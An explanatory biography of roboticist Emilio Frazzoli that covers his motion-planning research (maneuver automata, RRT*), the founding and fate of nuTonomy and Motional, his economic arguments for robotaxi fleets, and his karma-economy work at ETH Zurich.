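# Emilio Frazzoli: roboticist, co-founder of nuTonomy and professor at ETH Zurich

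## How did Emilio Frazzoli get from Rome to an MIT professorship, and what research made his name?

Emilio Frazzoli (born 1970) is an Italian aerospace engineer and roboticist who works on how vehicles plan their own movements. He taught at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign from 2001 to 2004, the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) from 2004 to 2006, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from 2006 to 2016. He co-founded the self-driving car company nuTonomy in 2013 and has been a professor at ETH Zurich, the Swiss federal institute of technology, since October 2016.

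His field is motion planning, which means computing a path or trajectory that takes a vehicle to its goal without collisions and within its physical limits. A path is a line through space, and a trajectory also specifies when the vehicle is at each point on that line. The difference matters when anything else is moving, since two cars can safely take the same path through a junction at different times but would collide if they followed the same trajectory.

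### Rome, the Navy and the move to MIT

Frazzoli took his Laurea, roughly a master's degree, in aeronautical engineering at Rome's Sapienza university in 1994. According to *Emilio Frazzoli*, a staff page from the European robotics project WALK-MAN, he spent the years until 1997 as an officer in the Italian Navy and working on spacecraft dynamics at ESOC, the European Space Agency's operations centre in Darmstadt, and at the space company Telespazio in Rome.

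Sources disagree on when he reached MIT. According to a 2007 profile from LIDS, the Laboratory for Information and Decision Systems where he did his doctoral research, he first came to the United States in 1999. But in a later guest lecture at MIT, *Emilio Frazzoli, CTO, nuTonomy*, he counted 15 years there, ten of them on the faculty, which leaves about five for the doctorate. His European jobs ran until 1997. If he arrived that year, he spent 14 years at MIT, close to the 15 he gave. If he arrived in 1999, he spent only 12 and finished his doctorate in two. None of these biographies gives an enrolment date, but 1997 is much more likely, and 1999 is probably a mistake.

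In 2001 Frazzoli was one of the few candidates to reach the last phase of the Italian Space Agency's astronaut selection. According to LIDS, he skipped that phase to finish his doctorate.

### The thesis: flying from a library of maneuvers

Frazzoli completed his thesis, *Robust hybrid control for autonomous vehicle motion planning*, in 2001 under the supervision of Munther Dahleh and Eric Feron. Its hardest test case was a small helicopter that had to use its full agility among obstacles and plan its route while flying.

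In *Real-Time Motion Planning for Agile Autonomous Vehicles*, Frazzoli, Dahleh and Feron (2002) explained why this is hard. Even a simple model of an aircraft, as a single rigid body, needs twelve numbers, or dimensions, to describe its state: three for position, three for orientation, and a rate of change for each. An algorithm that always finds a route if one exists, without relying on chance, appears to need time that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. They judged such algorithms practical only below about five dimensions. On a simple grid with ten values per dimension, for example, four dimensions make 10,000 cells and twelve make a trillion.

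When the gaps between obstacles are about as wide as the vehicle's turning circle, a planner can't treat the vehicle as if it could turn on the spot. Even with a controller following the planned collision-free line as best it can, the helicopter swings wide and hits something.

Frazzoli's answer was the maneuver automaton, a model that builds a vehicle's motion from a fixed library of steady motions and maneuvers. It relies on a symmetry: in uniform air, a helicopter handles the same way whatever its location or heading. A companion paper by Frazzoli, Dahleh and Feron, *Robust Hybrid Control for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning*, compares this to learning to drive on a driving school's grounds and then driving anywhere in the world. An engineer therefore needs to work out each motion only once, and the computer can shift and rotate it to start from the vehicle's current position and heading.

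The steady motions in the library, such as hovering, straight flight, level turns and climbing spirals, are called trim trajectories. During each one, the controls and the vehicle's velocities, as measured on board, stay constant. Geometrically, they are all helices, with a straight line as the limiting case. For an aircraft, four numbers describe each one: speed, climb angle, turning rate and sideslip. The designer lays a grid over the values the aircraft can reach and selects a finite set of trajectories from it.

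The thesis defines a maneuver narrowly, as a transition of finite duration between two trim trajectories, or from one back to itself. A barrel roll is a maneuver because it starts and ends in level flight, and a car's lane change is one too. Each maneuver has a known duration and displacement. Designers can obtain maneuvers from test flights with human pilots or by solving an optimisation problem in advance.

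This leaves the on-board computer with a much smaller problem. Between maneuvers, it can describe the vehicle's state with four continuous numbers for position and heading, plus a label for the current trim trajectory, instead of twelve continuous numbers. A plan becomes a list of maneuvers and the waiting times between them. Suppose a car has two trim trajectories, straight ahead at 10 metres per second and a left-hand arc of 20 metres' radius at the same speed, joined by a short fixed maneuver. The car covers 30 metres in three seconds on the first and turns through a right angle in about 3.1 seconds on the second. The planner has to find only these two durations. With a larger library, it must also choose the order of the maneuvers, which makes the task a mixed integer program, an optimisation over both discrete choices and continuous quantities.

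The vehicle can do only what the library contains, so the best plan available may be worse than the best flight physically possible. A richer library narrows that gap but restores some of the computation that the library saved. Much of the work also moves to a computationally heavy phase before take-off. Wind and modelling errors push a real helicopter off its nominal motion, so every entry in the library needs a feedback controller that brings the vehicle back towards it, which is why the title includes the word "robust".

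In the second part of the thesis, Frazzoli added a randomized planner to handle fixed and moving obstacles. It builds on the rapidly-exploring random tree (RRT), a method by Steven LaValle and James Kuffner that grows a tree of possible motions from the vehicle's starting point by extending branches toward random targets. Frazzoli's version assumes a guidance system that can bring the vehicle from any state to rest at any chosen place if nothing is in the way. The maneuver automaton can supply one. The planner picks random targets, uses the guidance system to compute motions toward them, and keeps the motions that avoid the obstacles. Because the guidance system accounts for the vehicle's dynamics, the vehicle can fly every branch.

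Frazzoli and colleagues showed that, if a solution exists, the probability of finding one approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of random samples grows. The rate depends on the geometry of the free space, not on the number of obstacles. They also showed that if computing time runs out before the tree reaches the goal, each intermediate milestone still has a guaranteed buffer time before any collision. If that buffer is infinite, the vehicle is safe indefinitely.

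These guarantees are useful for a machine that cannot pause to compute, but they depend on the guidance system performing as assumed. The convergence result applies to the long run, so it doesn't guarantee that the machine will find a route in the next half second, and any route it does find may be a poor one.

### Illinois, UCLA and a Land Rover called Talos

Frazzoli went to Illinois in 2001 as an assistant professor of aerospace engineering and moved to UCLA in 2004 as an assistant professor of mechanical and aerospace engineering. There he and his students built a small fleet of autonomous aircraft and an indoor system of "micro-cars" to test their theory. He returned to MIT in the autumn of 2006 as C.S. Draper Assistant Professor of Aeronautics and Astronautics.

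Frazzoli was promoted quickly at MIT. He was already an associate professor by November 2007, according to the MIT release *MIT's 'robocar' named a finalist in DARPA Urban Challenge*, and he left as a full professor, according to the IEEE Control Systems Society's biography, *Emilio Frazzoli*. Moblab's *Emilio Frazzoli* lists him as affiliated with MIT's Operations Research Center and as director of the Transportation@MIT initiative. He was also lead investigator of the Singapore research that laid the groundwork for nuTonomy.

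Until about 2005 he had worked mostly on aircraft. In his MIT lecture, he attributed his move to cars to the Grand Challenges, which he said "sounded cool". These were races for driverless vehicles run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the 2007 edition, the Urban Challenge, vehicles had to complete mock supply missions on paved and dirt roads, obeying California driving law among other robots and human-driven cars.

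MIT entered the Urban Challenge with Olin College and the Draper Laboratory. John Leonard led the team, and the MIT release lists Frazzoli among its key members. He also co-wrote the *Team MIT Urban Challenge Technical Report* (Leonard, Barrett and many others, 2007), which describes the team's methods. Their car, a Land Rover LR3 named Talos, relied mainly on its own sensors to find the road, and less on satellite positioning and prepared maps.

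Talos finished fourth. The Tech (2007), MIT's student newspaper, reported that 89 teams had entered, 11 reached the final and six finished, with Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and Virginia Tech ahead of MIT. Unlike MIT, all three had competed in earlier DARPA races. The course was nearly 60 miles long, according to MIT's team page.

MIT Technology Review's *MIT Comes in Fourth at Urban Challenge, Plays by Different Rules* (2007) described MIT's car moving jerkily on a dirt road, pausing on paved ones, nearly crashing head-on and colliding once. The collision was with Cornell's entry, Skynet, at low speed. Engineers from both universities investigated it together. In *The MIT – Cornell Collision and Why it Happened*, Fletcher, Teller and colleagues found causes in the design of both cars.

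Talos planned its motion with a version of RRT. Such planners usually found a feasible path quickly, then used rules of thumb to improve it until the vehicle had to move. Nobody had established whether these improvements would lead to the best path, or whether RRT alone would find it if left running.

### RRT*

It would not, as Sertac Karaman and Frazzoli proved in *Sampling-based Algorithms for Optimal Motion Planning* (2011). Karaman worked in the same MIT laboratory. The paper expanded on the preliminary *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithms for Optimal Motion Planning* (2010) and also introduced a repaired algorithm, RRT* (pronounced "RRT star"). Frazzoli is best known for this work.

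RRT* repeats one cycle thousands of times. It draws a random point in the free space, finds the nearest node of the tree and extends a straight segment from that node toward the point, up to a fixed length. If the segment is free of collisions, its end becomes a new node. Plain RRT does the same, then attaches the new node to the nearest one and never changes that connection.

RRT* instead examines all the nodes within a certain radius of the new node. For each one, it adds the cost of getting there from the start to the cost of the straight segment from there to the new node. It chooses the node with the lowest total among the collision-free options as the parent. Then, in a step called rewiring, it checks whether going through the new node would lower the cost of reaching any of the same neighbours, and if so, it replaces that neighbour's old link with one to the new node.

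In a made-up example, the nearest node is at distance 1 from the new one, and its path from the start has length 7. Another node is at distance 3, but its path has length 4. Plain RRT attaches the new node to the nearest one, for a total length of 7 + 1 = 8. RRT* attaches it to the other, for a total of 4 + 3 = 7. If a third node is at distance 2 from the new one and its current path has length 10, RRT* rewires it through the new node, which shortens its path to 7 + 2 = 9. The path to every node that branches off from it also becomes shorter by 1.

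The radius is the delicate part. With n nodes in a space of d dimensions, Karaman and Frazzoli set it to

r(n) = min{ γ (log n / n)^(1/d), η },

where η is the maximum step length and γ a constant. The radius shrinks as the tree fills the space, but slowly enough that the average number of neighbours keeps growing in proportion to log n. If it shrank faster, the guarantee of reaching the optimum would fail; if it shrank more slowly, the computation would grow. Their theorem requires

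γ > (2(1 + 1/d))^(1/d) · (μ / ζ)^(1/d),

with μ the volume of the free space and ζ the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. For an empty unit square this puts γ just above 0.98. Away from the edges, a new node then has about 21 neighbours in a tree of 1,000 nodes and about 28 in a tree of 10,000. A tenfold larger tree costs seven more comparisons per step.

The paper's two central results are that, as the number of samples goes to infinity, with probability 1 the cost of the best path converges to the optimum in RRT* but to a value strictly above the optimum in a plain RRT.

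The positive result holds only under certain conditions. Samples must be independent and must cover the whole free space, for instance uniformly. The cost of a path must never fall when the path is extended, and it must be bounded by a constant times the path's length. Nearby paths must have similar costs. There must also be an optimal path that can be deformed gradually into one that stays clear of obstacles by a fixed margin, though the optimal path itself may touch an obstacle. An optimal route through a gap of zero width does not qualify, because random samples would almost never land in the gap. A further assumption, that the points on optimal paths fill no volume, excludes trivial cases. It also means that RRT* gets ever closer to the optimum but has probability zero of reaching it exactly after any finite number of steps. The 2011 theorem covers a point moving along straight segments,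 so vehicles with momentum or a turning circle need an extension of it.

Karaman and Frazzoli ran both algorithms 500 times in a square with no obstacles, for 20,000 iterations each time. RRT's average cost ended up near √2 times the optimum, so its paths were about 41 percent too long, while RRT* converged to the optimum. With obstacles, RRT's average was about 1.5 times the optimum. That test had two routes around the obstacles, and RRT often found the wrong one first and ended at around twice the optimal cost. In runs of up to a million iterations, the ratio of RRT*'s running time to RRT's levelled off at a constant, as their complexity analysis had predicted. Anyone already using RRT could therefore switch to RRT* for little extra computing time, which surely helped it spread.

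Solovey, Janson and colleagues, including Frazzoli himself, later identified a gap in the proof in *Revisiting the Asymptotic Optimality of RRT* (2019). The original argument covers a near-optimal path with small overlapping balls and shows that, for each pair of neighbouring balls, the algorithm draws a sample in the first and later one in the second. But to trace the whole path, the growing tree needs a single chain of samples drawn in order from start to goal, and correct order within each pair does not guarantee that. The later sample of one pair and the earlier sample of the next may be different points in the same ball, drawn in the wrong order. Rewiring may not fix this, because it changes links only around the newest node.

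Their repair treats time as an extra dimension and changes the exponent in the radius from 1/d to 1/(d + 1). In the plane, with 10,000 nodes and ignoring constants, the radius becomes about three times larger. The number of neighbours then grows roughly with the cube root of the number of nodes instead of its logarithm, which requires noticeably more computation. The guarantee is also slightly different. For any tolerance chosen in advance, the probability that the path's cost is within that tolerance of the optimum tends to 1. RRT* may still succeed with the original radius, but the 2011 argument did not prove that it does.

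Even so, practice seems not to have changed. *Does RRT\* Work on Uneven Terrain Meshes?* (2026) still presents the algorithm with the radius and the condition on γ from 2011. A current textbook, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), credits Karaman and Frazzoli with the first rigorous study of asymptotic optimality, meaning convergence to the best path, in this family of planners. In 2022 the pair received a Test of Time award for the RRT\* papers.

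By the time the 2011 paper appeared, RRT* had already steered a full-size robotic forklift. Karaman and Frazzoli ended the paper with a list of harder problems, including vehicles with real dynamics and constraints such as the rules of the road. RRT* finds the best path only after someone has defined a way to score paths, which is difficult to do for a car in traffic.

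## How did nuTonomy begin, and what became of it?

In 2009, two years after the DARPA Urban Challenge, Frazzoli learned that a group at MIT was writing a proposal for research on urban mobility in Singapore. He admitted in his MIT lecture that he wanted to join because he wanted to go to Singapore. He phoned the organiser, Cynthia Barnhart, who later became MIT's chancellor, and offered his knowledge of self-driving cars, but she asked what they had to do with urban mobility.

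Frazzoli had to invent an answer on the spot. He said a passenger could call a car with a smartphone app, ride to a destination and get out, and the car would then drive off to fetch someone else or to park. At the time, Uber was a handful of people with black cars in San Francisco. Barnhart let him join, and Frazzoli began to suspect that his "excuse" was a good idea. The idea, a shared fleet of self-driving cars that passengers call when they need one, is now usually called a robotaxi service or autonomous mobility on demand.

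### Golf carts and a census of trips

The programme, Future Urban Mobility, was part of the Singapore-MIT Alliance for Research and Technology. Through it Frazzoli helped develop driverless golf carts and test them in a public garden, according to MIT News' *Startup Bringing Driverless Taxi Service to Singapore* (2016). Ackerman reported in *nuTonomy to Test World's First Fully Autonomous Taxi Service in Singapore* that the carts carried tourists for a week. The IEEE Control Systems Society credits Frazzoli's group with the first demonstration of a robotaxi service to the public, though a garden is much easier to drive in than a city street.

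The group also worked out how many shared self-driving cars a whole city would need. *Toward a Systematic Approach to the Design and Evaluation of Automated Mobility-on-Demand* (2014), which Frazzoli wrote with Spieser, Treleaven and other colleagues, modeled replacing all personal transport in Singapore with such cars. The demand figures came from a 2008 government survey in which 10,840 households, just under 1 percent of the total, listed their trips on a recent weekday. The survey yielded 56,673 usable trips, which scale up to about six million a day for the whole population. Traffic speeds came from a week of GPS records in 2012 for more than 10,000 taxis.

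Their first calculation gives the smallest fleet that can keep up with demand at all. The cars together must be able to cover distance at least as fast as passengers ask for it:

m > Σ λ(d + e) / Σ v,

where m is the number of cars and the sums run over the hours of the day. In each hour, λ is the number of trips requested, d the average distance with a passenger, e the average distance a car must drive empty to its next pick-up, and v the distance one car can cover. Suppose that 1,000 people an hour each travel 8 kilometres, that the cars average 25 kilometres an hour, and that each trip requires 2 kilometres of empty driving. The fleet then needs more than 400 cars. Anyone who forgets the empty driving gets 320.

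Earlier estimates often left it out. Spieser and colleagues set a lower limit on e using the "earth mover's distance", the least work needed to reshape one heap of soil into another. Here the first heap is the pattern of drop-offs and the second is the pattern of pick-ups. The two patterns differ a lot in the morning, when cars drop people off in business districts and the next passengers are waiting in the suburbs.

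For Singapore, the formula gives 92,693 cars, about one for every 12 households. That many cars would only keep the queue of passengers from growing forever, and the waits would be far too long. So the group divided the city into 100 regions and modelled the movement of cars between them as a network of queues. With 200,000 cars, a passenger would find a free car in their region about 90 percent of the time in mid-afternoon but only half the time in the morning rush. In simulations, the longest average waits were around 30 minutes with 250,000 cars and under 15 minutes with 300,000.

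Singapore had 779,890 passenger vehicles in 2011, so 300,000 is 38 percent of that total, though Spieser and colleagues round this down to a third. In ETH's own account, *Algorithms take the wheel*, Schlaefli (2018) gives 350,000 cars in place of 800,000. The 800,000 is fair rounding, but the 350,000 does not match the paper. MIT News has the right numbers but mistakenly calls the 780,000 vehicles taxis.

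The survey also includes trips by bus and train, which is a bigger problem than the rounding. The model therefore moves those passengers into cars that each serve one booking at a time, yet assumes that traffic still moves at 2012 speeds. The paper acknowledges that empty trips would increase the total distance driven, but leaves the effect on congestion to future research. The study gives a good idea of how many cars would be enough if the roads stayed as clear as they were, but it doesn't show whether Singapore's roads could carry those cars during the morning rush hour.

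The estimate still impressed the government. Frazzoli told MIT News that his group had first asked for permission to test cars in Singapore, and "then they were asking us to come test."

### From consultancy to takeover

Frazzoli and Karl Iagnemma, who directed MIT's Robotic Mobility Group, had spent years telling researchers and carmakers about the benefits of driverless cars. "But no one was paying attention," Frazzoli said. In 2013 they founded nuTonomy to build the cars themselves, with Iagnemma as chief executive and Frazzoli as chief technology officer.

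The company started as a consultancy and relied on small contracts from the car industry. For Jaguar Land Rover, it worked on a car that could drop off its driver at a shopping centre and find its own parking space. In 2015 it turned to running taxis in Singapore. According to Ackerman, it closed a seed round of $3.6 million in January 2016. By March it had 25 employees in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and Singapore, some of them from the golf-cart team, and its cars had completed an obstacle course in Singapore without incident.

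nuTonomy wrote software and left the building of cars to others. Its planner ranked the rules of the road, so that a car could cross into the other lane to pass a double-parked vehicle. To work out its own position, the car scanned the buildings around it with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. Frazzoli told MIT News that this had worked in a Michigan whiteout, when snow hid everything on the ground.

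nuTonomy's public trial of self-driving taxis opened in August 2016 in One North, a Singapore business district. The company gave free rides to a limited number of invited residents, with an engineer in each car to take over if necessary. In October, one of the cars hit a lorry at low speed while changing lanes, but nobody was injured. The company also tested daily in Boston's Seaport district, with the city's permission.

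In October 2017 the car-parts maker Delphi, which soon renamed itself Aptiv, agreed to buy nuTonomy for $400 million, plus about $50 million in possible later payments. Frazzoli still appeared as nuTonomy's chief technology officer around the start of 2018. By the middle of that year, Aptiv had 30 BMWs on the Las Vegas Strip that anyone could book through the ride-hailing company Lyft. The cars carried safety drivers, although Schlaefli calls them driverless.

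### Motional

In 2020 Aptiv and the South Korean carmaker Hyundai formed a joint venture, soon named Motional. The news article *Motional puts AI at center of robotaxi reboot* values it at $4 billion. Frazzoli was its chief scientist until March 2021, so he bears little responsibility for what happened after he left.

Motional missed a deadline to start a driverless service with Lyft. In December 2022 it began carrying Uber passengers in Las Vegas, in electric Hyundai Ioniq 5s with an operator behind the wheel. Motional (2022) presented this as the start of a ten-year partnership that might reach millions of riders. The company planned to remove the operators in 2023 but missed that deadline too. Aptiv then stopped funding the company. In 2024 Motional cut about 40 percent of its workforce and paused its commercial service, according to The Next Web's *Uber relaunches Motional robotaxis in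 Las Vegas* (2026). Hyundai provided another $1 billion to keep the company going. Successive layoffs reduced the staff from a peak of about 1,400 to fewer than 600.

The technology also changed. Tech Brew's *Hyundai-backed AV company Motional gets back on the road* (2026) reports that Motional now wants a middle way between many specialised machine-learning models, which it considers too expensive, and a single model for everything, which it considers limited in performance. Motional now relies much more on learned behaviour than nuTonomy, which used ranked rules.

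Uber passengers could ride with Motional again from 13 March 2026, at first with an operator. Major (2026), Motional's chief executive, wrote in *Motional Robotaxis Now Available on Uber in Las Vegas* that the company had by then given more than 130,000 public rides. Motional's *Put to the Test* lists three safety reviews before the operators left, by Hyundai, Uber and the German testing company TÜV SÜD. Only TÜV SÜD's review came from outside the business, since Hyundai owns most of Motional and Uber sells its rides.

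On 2 December 2026, Motional began paid rides with nobody in the driver's seat. The service launched with only "a handful of vehicles", with more to come by the end of the year, according to Dnistran in *Hyundai's Robotaxi Service Is Now Fully Driverless*. Passengers pay the normal Uber fare. Motional's rivals in Las Vegas are Waymo, Google's sister company, and Amazon's Zoox, according to TechSpot's *Robotaxi race heats up in Las Vegas as Hyundai and Uber enter* (2026). On 3 December, Hyundai's executive chair, Chung Euisun, told reporters that "it is true that we are lagging ..." Tesla and Chinese cars in self-driving (Nam, *Hyundai Motor's Motional begins commercial service of robotaxi in Las Vegas*, 2026). He expects to catch up in about two years.

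### Why fleets, and not cars for sale

Frazzoli made his economic case most fully in the MIT lecture. He probably gave the lecture around the start of 2018, since he said Waymo had driven three million miles, and Schlaefli reports that Waymo announced about five million in February 2018.

Most people, he said, justify self-driving cars by the lives they would save. He thought the larger prize was a different way of using cars, and he tried to put a price on each benefit for the United States:

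| Source of benefit | Frazzoli's estimate, per year |
|---|---|
| Road accidents, economic cost | $300 billion |
| Road accidents, pain and suffering | $600 billion |
| Congestion | $100 billion |
| Health cost of congestion | $50 billion |
| Time that people now spend driving | $1.2 trillion |
| Car sharing that works | $2 trillion |

He called these back-of-the-envelope figures and claimed only that the orders of magnitude were right. He valued drivers' time by multiplying the hours Americans spend at the wheel by half the median wage. To estimate the value of car sharing, he assumed that one shared car replaces four private ones, in line with the Singapore study. Other researchers had gone as high as ten, but he found that number suspiciously round.

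Frazzoli said car sharing is something "everybody loves, but nobody uses". Cars pile up where people leave them, so they are missing where people want them. A car that can move with nobody inside solves this problem, and he considered that ability the one feature that makes a fundamental difference.

The $2 trillion is the least reliable of his numbers, and his earlier work with Spieser and colleagues gives reason to doubt it. That work compared the yearly cost of different kinds of car, counting both money and the user's time. For an average American, a conventional private car came to $29,610, a private self-driving car to $17,976 and a share in a self-driving fleet to $15,256. About four-fifths of the saving therefore comes from not having to drive, and only a fifth from sharing. In Singapore, where heavy taxes make owning a car very expensive, sharing accounts for about half of the saving.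 It is hard to see how sharing could also account for almost half of the benefit in the United States, as he claimed in the lecture.

The 2014 totals also depend on a guess about how people value time in a self-driving car, which nobody had measured. The group valued it at 20 percent of the median wage, compared with an average of 67 percent for time spent on a conventional car. For Americans, time makes up nearly all of the difference between owning a conventional car and joining the fleet, and the saving in money alone is about $1,600 a year.

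Frazzoli's argument about who can afford the technology is stronger. A private buyer saves driving time, which Frazzoli valued at about $20,000 over ten years. To leave room for a profit, the sensors and computers would have to cost no more than a few thousand dollars. A taxi company that runs a car around the clock needs at least three drivers, at about $100,000 a year, so the price of a good lidar matters little by comparison.

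The $20,000 looks low. His $1.2 trillion a year is about $4,400 for each of the roughly 270 million American vehicles, and ten years of that would be worth more than $30,000 today at ordinary interest rates. But even at $40,000, the private buyer would gain far less than the taxi company.

A fleet operator has other advantages. It can choose one district and avoid driving in bad weather, while a private buyer expects the car to work everywhere. It can employ mechanics to calibrate the sensors. It needs detailed maps only of the area it serves, and its own cars can keep those maps up to date. Frazzoli added that mapping costs would grow only with the square root of the number of customers. That seems wrong, because if streets and people are evenly spread, doubling the area doubles both the length of road and the number of customers, but the rest of his argument doesn't depend on it.

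Frazzoli was not much worried about taxi drivers' jobs. When Singapore's Ministry of Manpower once summoned him, he feared it would shut him down for putting drivers out of work. He learned instead that the city wanted more buses and could not find people to drive them. He also calculated that if everyone in the world travelled by Uber, one person in seven would have to drive for it. He conceded that drivers' wages would probably fall.

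### Against levels 2 and 3

The engineering association SAE grades driving automation on a six-step scale, from 0 (none) to 5 (no driver needed anywhere). At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At level 3, the driver may look away but must take over when alerted. At level 4, the car needs no driver under certain conditions, such as within one city.

Frazzoli called the numbering a "horrible idea" because it implies that the industry should work through the levels in order. In his view, levels 2 and 3 go against human nature. The better a car drives, the harder it is to keep watching it, and the less prepared the driver is when it fails. Frazzoli, a former professor of aeronautics, said airliner accidents rose after autopilots were introduced, as pilots lost track of what the machine was doing, but he gave no figures. Airlines learned to manage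 the problem, but their pilots are highly trained, whereas many motorists have had no driving instruction since they were 16.

The middle levels also bring few of the benefits in his table. A driver who must supervise the car gets no time back, and a car that needs a driver cannot come when a passenger calls. He therefore favoured starting at level 4 in a small area and then enlarging the area, as nuTonomy did and as he believed Waymo and Uber did. Most carmakers instead added assistance features to cars they were already selling by the million.

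### How his forecasts fared

In the lecture Frazzoli predicted that people would be able to arrive in a new city and summon a self-driving car "within a couple of years". Waymo opened a driverless service to the public around Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020, so his prediction was close for a single city. He was much too hopeful about his own company. In 2016 he had expected nuTonomy to have thousands of driverless taxis in Singapore in a few years, but it never did, and its successor did not put a handful on the road in Las Vegas until December 2026.

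He was more cautious about private cars. In the lecture he said it would be at least 20 years before a customer could walk into a dealership and buy a car that drives itself home. In December 2018 he told Schlaefli it would take at least 15. These forecasts run to about 2038 and 2033, so they could still turn out wrong, but he was right that fleets would come first.

His third prediction was that self-driving cars would eventually be safer than human drivers, but that it might take a fairly long time to be sure. Waymo's three million miles had little statistical weight, because Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each death on the road. If a fleet has driven n miles without a death, statisticians can be 95 percent confident only that its true death rate per mile is below about 3/n. To show with that confidence that it is safer than human drivers, a fleet would need to drive about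 240 million miles without a death.

Motional had logged just over one million test miles before its driverless launch, with operators on board, which is far too few to show whether its cars are safer than human drivers. Waymo passed 100 million driverless miles in 2025, enough to compare injury rates. Its rate of injury crashes has been well below that of human drivers, so the answer on injuries came sooner for the largest fleet than Frazzoli's caution suggested. The evidence on deaths takes longer to collect, and he also pointed out that a company has to validate the system again after every change to the software.

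## What has he done at ETH Zurich, with whom, and how has he been honoured?

In December 2015, eight months before nuTonomy's first public taxi rides, the ETH Board, which governs Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, appointed Frazzoli Full Professor of Dynamic Systems and Control at ETH Zurich. The board wrote in *Appointments and departures of professors at the two Federal Institutes of Technology* (2015) that his findings on smart urban mobility had "attracted huge interest worldwide", and that it expected him to strengthen ETH's work on controlling autonomous vehicles and transport systems. It called him an expert in algorithmic robotics but did not mention RRT*, so the Singapore research probably mattered more to the appointment than the algorithm did.

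He started at ETH in October 2016 and kept his company job through nuTonomy's changes of owner. A later biography from LIDS lists him as both chief scientist of Aptiv's self-driving group and an ETH professor. He returned to full-time academic work when he left Motional in March 2021.

His group belongs to the Institute for Dynamic Systems and Control, in ETH's Department of Mechanical and Process Engineering. ETH Zurich slides from about 2019 list two senior assistants, three doctoral students, three technical staff and around 15 bachelor's and master's students. The group had built an autonomous go-kart that planned its trajectories at up to 20 kilometres an hour and could follow them at up to 32. It also studied robotaxi fleets, including where empty cars should wait when there is no model of demand. It used Duckietown, a model town for small self-driving robots, and Duckietown's competition,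 the AI Driving Olympics, for teaching and quick experiments.

Frazzoli also helped to run ETH's Center for Sustainable Future Mobility, though his exact rank is uncertain. After he had left Motional, Sauvain published a statement in *SAAM's new Board of Directors* in which Frazzoli called himself deputy director of the newly established centre. The Org, a website of staff profiles, lists him as the centre's director but gives no dates. ETH may have promoted him, but The Org is the only source for the directorship.

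In the abstract of a talk at KAUST, a Saudi university, Frazzoli described control and perception as very hard but well studied. He now considers the open problem to be deciding how engineers want the vehicles to behave, both as single cars and as fleets.

### Karma: bidding without money

Frazzoli and Andrea Censi, from the same ETH institute, co-wrote *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2022), which proposed a way to allocate scarce resources without money. When ride-hailing companies are short of cars, they usually raise the price until enough people give up, so the cars go to people who can afford them, who may not be those who need them most.

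Each user holds a whole number of karma points, which other users cannot see. When two people want the same thing, such as the nearest free car, each secretly bids anything from zero to their full balance. The higher bid wins, and a coin toss settles a tie. Under a rule called "pay bid to peer", the winner's bid goes to the loser. Under "pay bid to society", it goes into a pot that the system shares out among all users. Under both rules the total stays constant, and people build up a balance by giving way.

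Suppose a traveller with a flight to catch and a shopper both want the last car, and each has 10 points. Missing the car would cause the traveller 10 units of inconvenience and the shopper 1. The traveller bids 6, the shopper bids 1, and the traveller gets the car. If the traveller's 6 points go to the shopper, the traveller ends up with 4 points and the shopper with 16. If they are instead shared among everyone in the city, and every other pair behaves the same way, half the people give up 6 points and everyone gets 3 back. The traveller then has 7 points and the shopper 13. The advantage of the second rule is that the shopper's reward does not depend on happening to meet someone desperate.

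In many repeated games, players deter cheating by punishing it, but passengers cannot do this because nobody can check whether someone is really in a hurry. Karma instead limits how often anyone can claim that a trip is urgent.

A sensible bidder therefore has to weigh this trip against later ones. With urgency u and karma k, the best bid b is the one that maximises

−u · P(lose | b) + α · E[V(u′, k′)],

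where P(lose | b) is the chance of losing with that bid, u′ and k′ are the urgency and karma at the next contest, V is the value of being in that position, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight a person gives to the future. At α = 0.98, a cost 50 contests away still counts for about 36 percent of its size. At α = 0, people might as well bid everything they have every time, and the car would go to whoever had the most karma.

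Each person's best bid depends on how others bid, and bidding changes how karma is distributed. Elokda and colleagues proved that for any average amount of karma there is at least one stationary Nash equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, everyone follows a bidding policy that no one can gain by abandoning alone, and the distribution of karma and urgency stays the same. They did not establish whether there is only one equilibrium or whether real people would learn to reach it.

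To see how much a good equilibrium can help, suppose that each person independently has an urgent trip one time in ten, and that losing carries a penalty of 10 if the trip is urgent and 1 if it isn't. A coin toss gives the loser an average penalty of 1.9. Strict turn-taking gives the same average because it also ignores urgency. A dispatcher who knew how urgent each trip was and always served the more urgent person would reduce the average to 1.09, since the loser would face the penalty of 10 only when both trips were urgent.

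The paper's own test case uses the same two levels of urgency but lets people foresee an urgent trip, as they would the day before a flight. The average balance is 10 points. Elokda and colleagues found efficiency close to the dispatcher's across a wide range of settings and with every karma rule they tried. They calculated this numerically rather than proving it, and they assumed that everyone bids optimally. When they modelled people who differ from one another, some unwanted effects appeared, which they tried to fix by changing how the system redistributes karma.

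Real people don't bid optimally. In *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma*, Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2024), without Frazzoli, recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, repeatedly paired them at random, and had them bid karma as their urgency varied. Almost everyone did at least as well as under random allocation. People whose bids were, on average, within one point of the optimal bid gained the most, but those who were off by three or four points still gained. These results are encouraging for an unfamiliar currency, although random allocation is an easy benchmark to beat.

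The 2022 paper cites only one real-life example of a similar system, in which American food banks bid "shares" for donated food. Using the idea for taxis would raise problems outside the model. The pot is shared out per person, so someone with two accounts would get two portions, and the operator would have to check identities. A ride-hailing company would also give up the extra revenue from high prices at busy times, and has no obvious reason to do so.

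Public roads look like a better fit, and the researchers have moved in that direction. According to dblp's *BibTeX records* of his publications, Frazzoli co-wrote two conference papers in 2023 on using karma to manage traffic at bottlenecks, one of them with priority lanes. In 2024 he co-wrote *To Spend or to Gain*, on how bidders can learn as they bid. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) extends the rules to several resources, with each user splitting one balance among them. In principle, a driver could then save karma on the motorway and spend it at a charging station.

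### Co-design

A robot's designers usually choose its sensors, computer and software one after another, often in separate teams. But each choice limits the others. A cheap camera, for example, may need software that runs only on a powerful computer, which in turn needs a bigger battery. Co-design treats these choices as one problem. The designer writes down what each component provides and requires, and an algorithm searches for the combinations that meet every requirement with the least money, energy or weight.

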